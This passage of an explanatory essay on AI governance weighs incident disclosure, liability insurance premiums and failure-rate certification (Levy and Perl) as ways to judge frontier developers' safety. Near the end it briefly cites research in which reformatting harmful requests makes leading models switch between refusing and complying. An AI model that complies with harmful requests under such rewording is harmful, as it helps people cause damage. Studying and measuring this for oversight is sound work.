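Disclosure also has benefits for a company, which the example leaves out. Freedman and Hadfield give both companies credit for coming forward. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the models were. That seems far-fetched when the companies were reporting crimes against real businesses, but a company that sells hacking-capable models to defenders may lose fewer customers over such a report than a bank would over a robbery. For a developer that cares only about profit, the penalty for disclosing probably still outweighs the benefit, especially now that the first companies to disclose may face investigations.

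### What an insurance premium could reveal

Lawsuits can expose harm that a developer kept quiet, because a court can order the developer to hand over internal documents. But they often take years, so the record they leave is mostly about models the developer has since replaced, and they often end in confidential settlements. An insurance premium is more useful in principle because it is a forecast. An insurer multiplies the chance of each loss by its size and adds a margin for costs, profit and the capital it must hold in reserve.

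If a severe incident would cost an insurer $1 billion and the insurer adds a 40% margin, the developer at 1% in the earlier example would pay $14 million a year and the one at 8% would pay $112 million. If both premiums were public, anyone could compare the two developers without reading an audit report. The insurer would have a strong reason to get the figures right because it loses money if it charges a risky developer too little, whereas an auditor that passes a risky developer usually keeps its fee. Nuclear utilities already have a similar arrangement, in which their insurer charges less to stations with the best private grades.

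The AI insurance on sale in 2026 mostly covers smaller, more ordinary losses. The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered AI systems that perform worse than promised since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began working through a start-up called Armilla to cover companies whose chatbots make costly mistakes. Other insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can add to business liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' pending requests for exclusions, so that companies know whether they are covered.

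Developers can buy only limited cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law. In the table, two invented developers have policies with a $300 million cap.

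| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a $100 million loss | 2% | 1% |
| Annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe | None | 0.2% |
| Expected harm | $2 million | $201 million |
| Expected payout with a $300 million cap | $2 million | $1.6 million |
| Expected payout if the policy excludes catastrophes | $2 million | $1 million |

B would pay a lower premium than A, even though B's expected harm is 100 times as great. The insurer would be right to charge B less, because it prices only the losses it would have to pay. A published premium could therefore badly mislead outsiders unless the cap and exclusions were published with it, and even then they could learn almost nothing from it about the largest risks.

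Insurers also lack the records they would need to estimate those risks. A car insurer can learn from millions of accidents, but no insurer has paid a claim for an AI catastrophe. Insurers would have to rely on questionnaires, audits and perhaps the same certificate that every developer holds, so premiums would vary mainly with the size of the company. Freedman and Hadfield hope that independent verification will make an insurance market possible, but premiums would differ with safety only if verifiers told insurers more than whether a developer passed.

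Another difficulty is that thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so one flaw could lead to claims from all of them in the same week. Burglary is easier to insure because a burglary at one shop doesn't make one at the next more likely, so an insurer can spread the risk across many customers. An insurer covering a widely used model has to hold enough capital to pay many claims at once, and it charges customers for that. A high premium may therefore reflect how popular a model is as well as how dangerous it is.

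Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buy only from frontier developers whose insurance explicitly covers AI-related risks. This wouldn't solve the problem of caps, but insurers would have to state in writing which harms they would cover. If several insurers covered five developers for model theft and all refused the sixth, a customer would have reason to suspect that the sixth was a greater risk, even though all six held the same certificate.

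### Certifying a maximum failure rate

Certification can also take outcomes into account by setting a maximum failure rate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority decide how often an AI system may fail and in what range of conditions it has to work. A tester then estimates the system's failure rate in those conditions and adds a margin of error. The system gets a certificate only if the total is within the limit.

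One example is a camera system that brakes automatically when it detects a pedestrian. The proposed failure limit comes from aviation, which allows a critical system such as flight control no more than one failure in a billion hours. The authority divides this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, according to how often a car would encounter each. The tester takes images in which the system correctly recognised a pedestrian, randomly distorts each one many times, and records the system's confidence in its most plausible wrong answer each time. If these confidence levels follow a bell curve, the tester can estimate how often the system would make a mistake, even if it made none in the sample. The tester then averages these estimates over many images.

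Levy and Perl present this as a proof of concept and did not certify a real braking system, which would be extremely hard at the limit they chose. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event is six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand distorted images are too few to show whether the curve still fits that far out. Their formula also requires about 2.3 billion billion images to get the margin of error down to one in a billion with 99% confidence. Direct testing would take 4.6 billion hours of driving without a failure.

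The method works less well for language models. When testers add random typing errors to a sentence, the model's confidence levels often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. The estimates can still be close. In one test, the method estimated a model's reliability at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error is more than a million times the failure rate in the driving example.

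The certificate also covers only random faults in conditions that the authority listed beforehand. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar situations, where the worst risks from frontier AI are likely to arise. A system can also meet its specification and still cause harm if the specification was badly chosen. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software did what its designers had specified, using readings from a faulty sensor. Levy and Perl praise aviation's record by noting that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under its main standard, but that measure leaves out crashes in which the software met a bad specification.

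A maximum failure rate for frontier developers is more realistic when failures are common enough to measure. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. If a model refused 300 randomly chosen harmful requests in a row, a tester could show with 95% confidence that it complies less than 1% of the time. The authority would have to say publicly what failure rate it accepts. If the tester also published each model's estimated failure rate along with the pass, outsiders could compare developers that had all passed.
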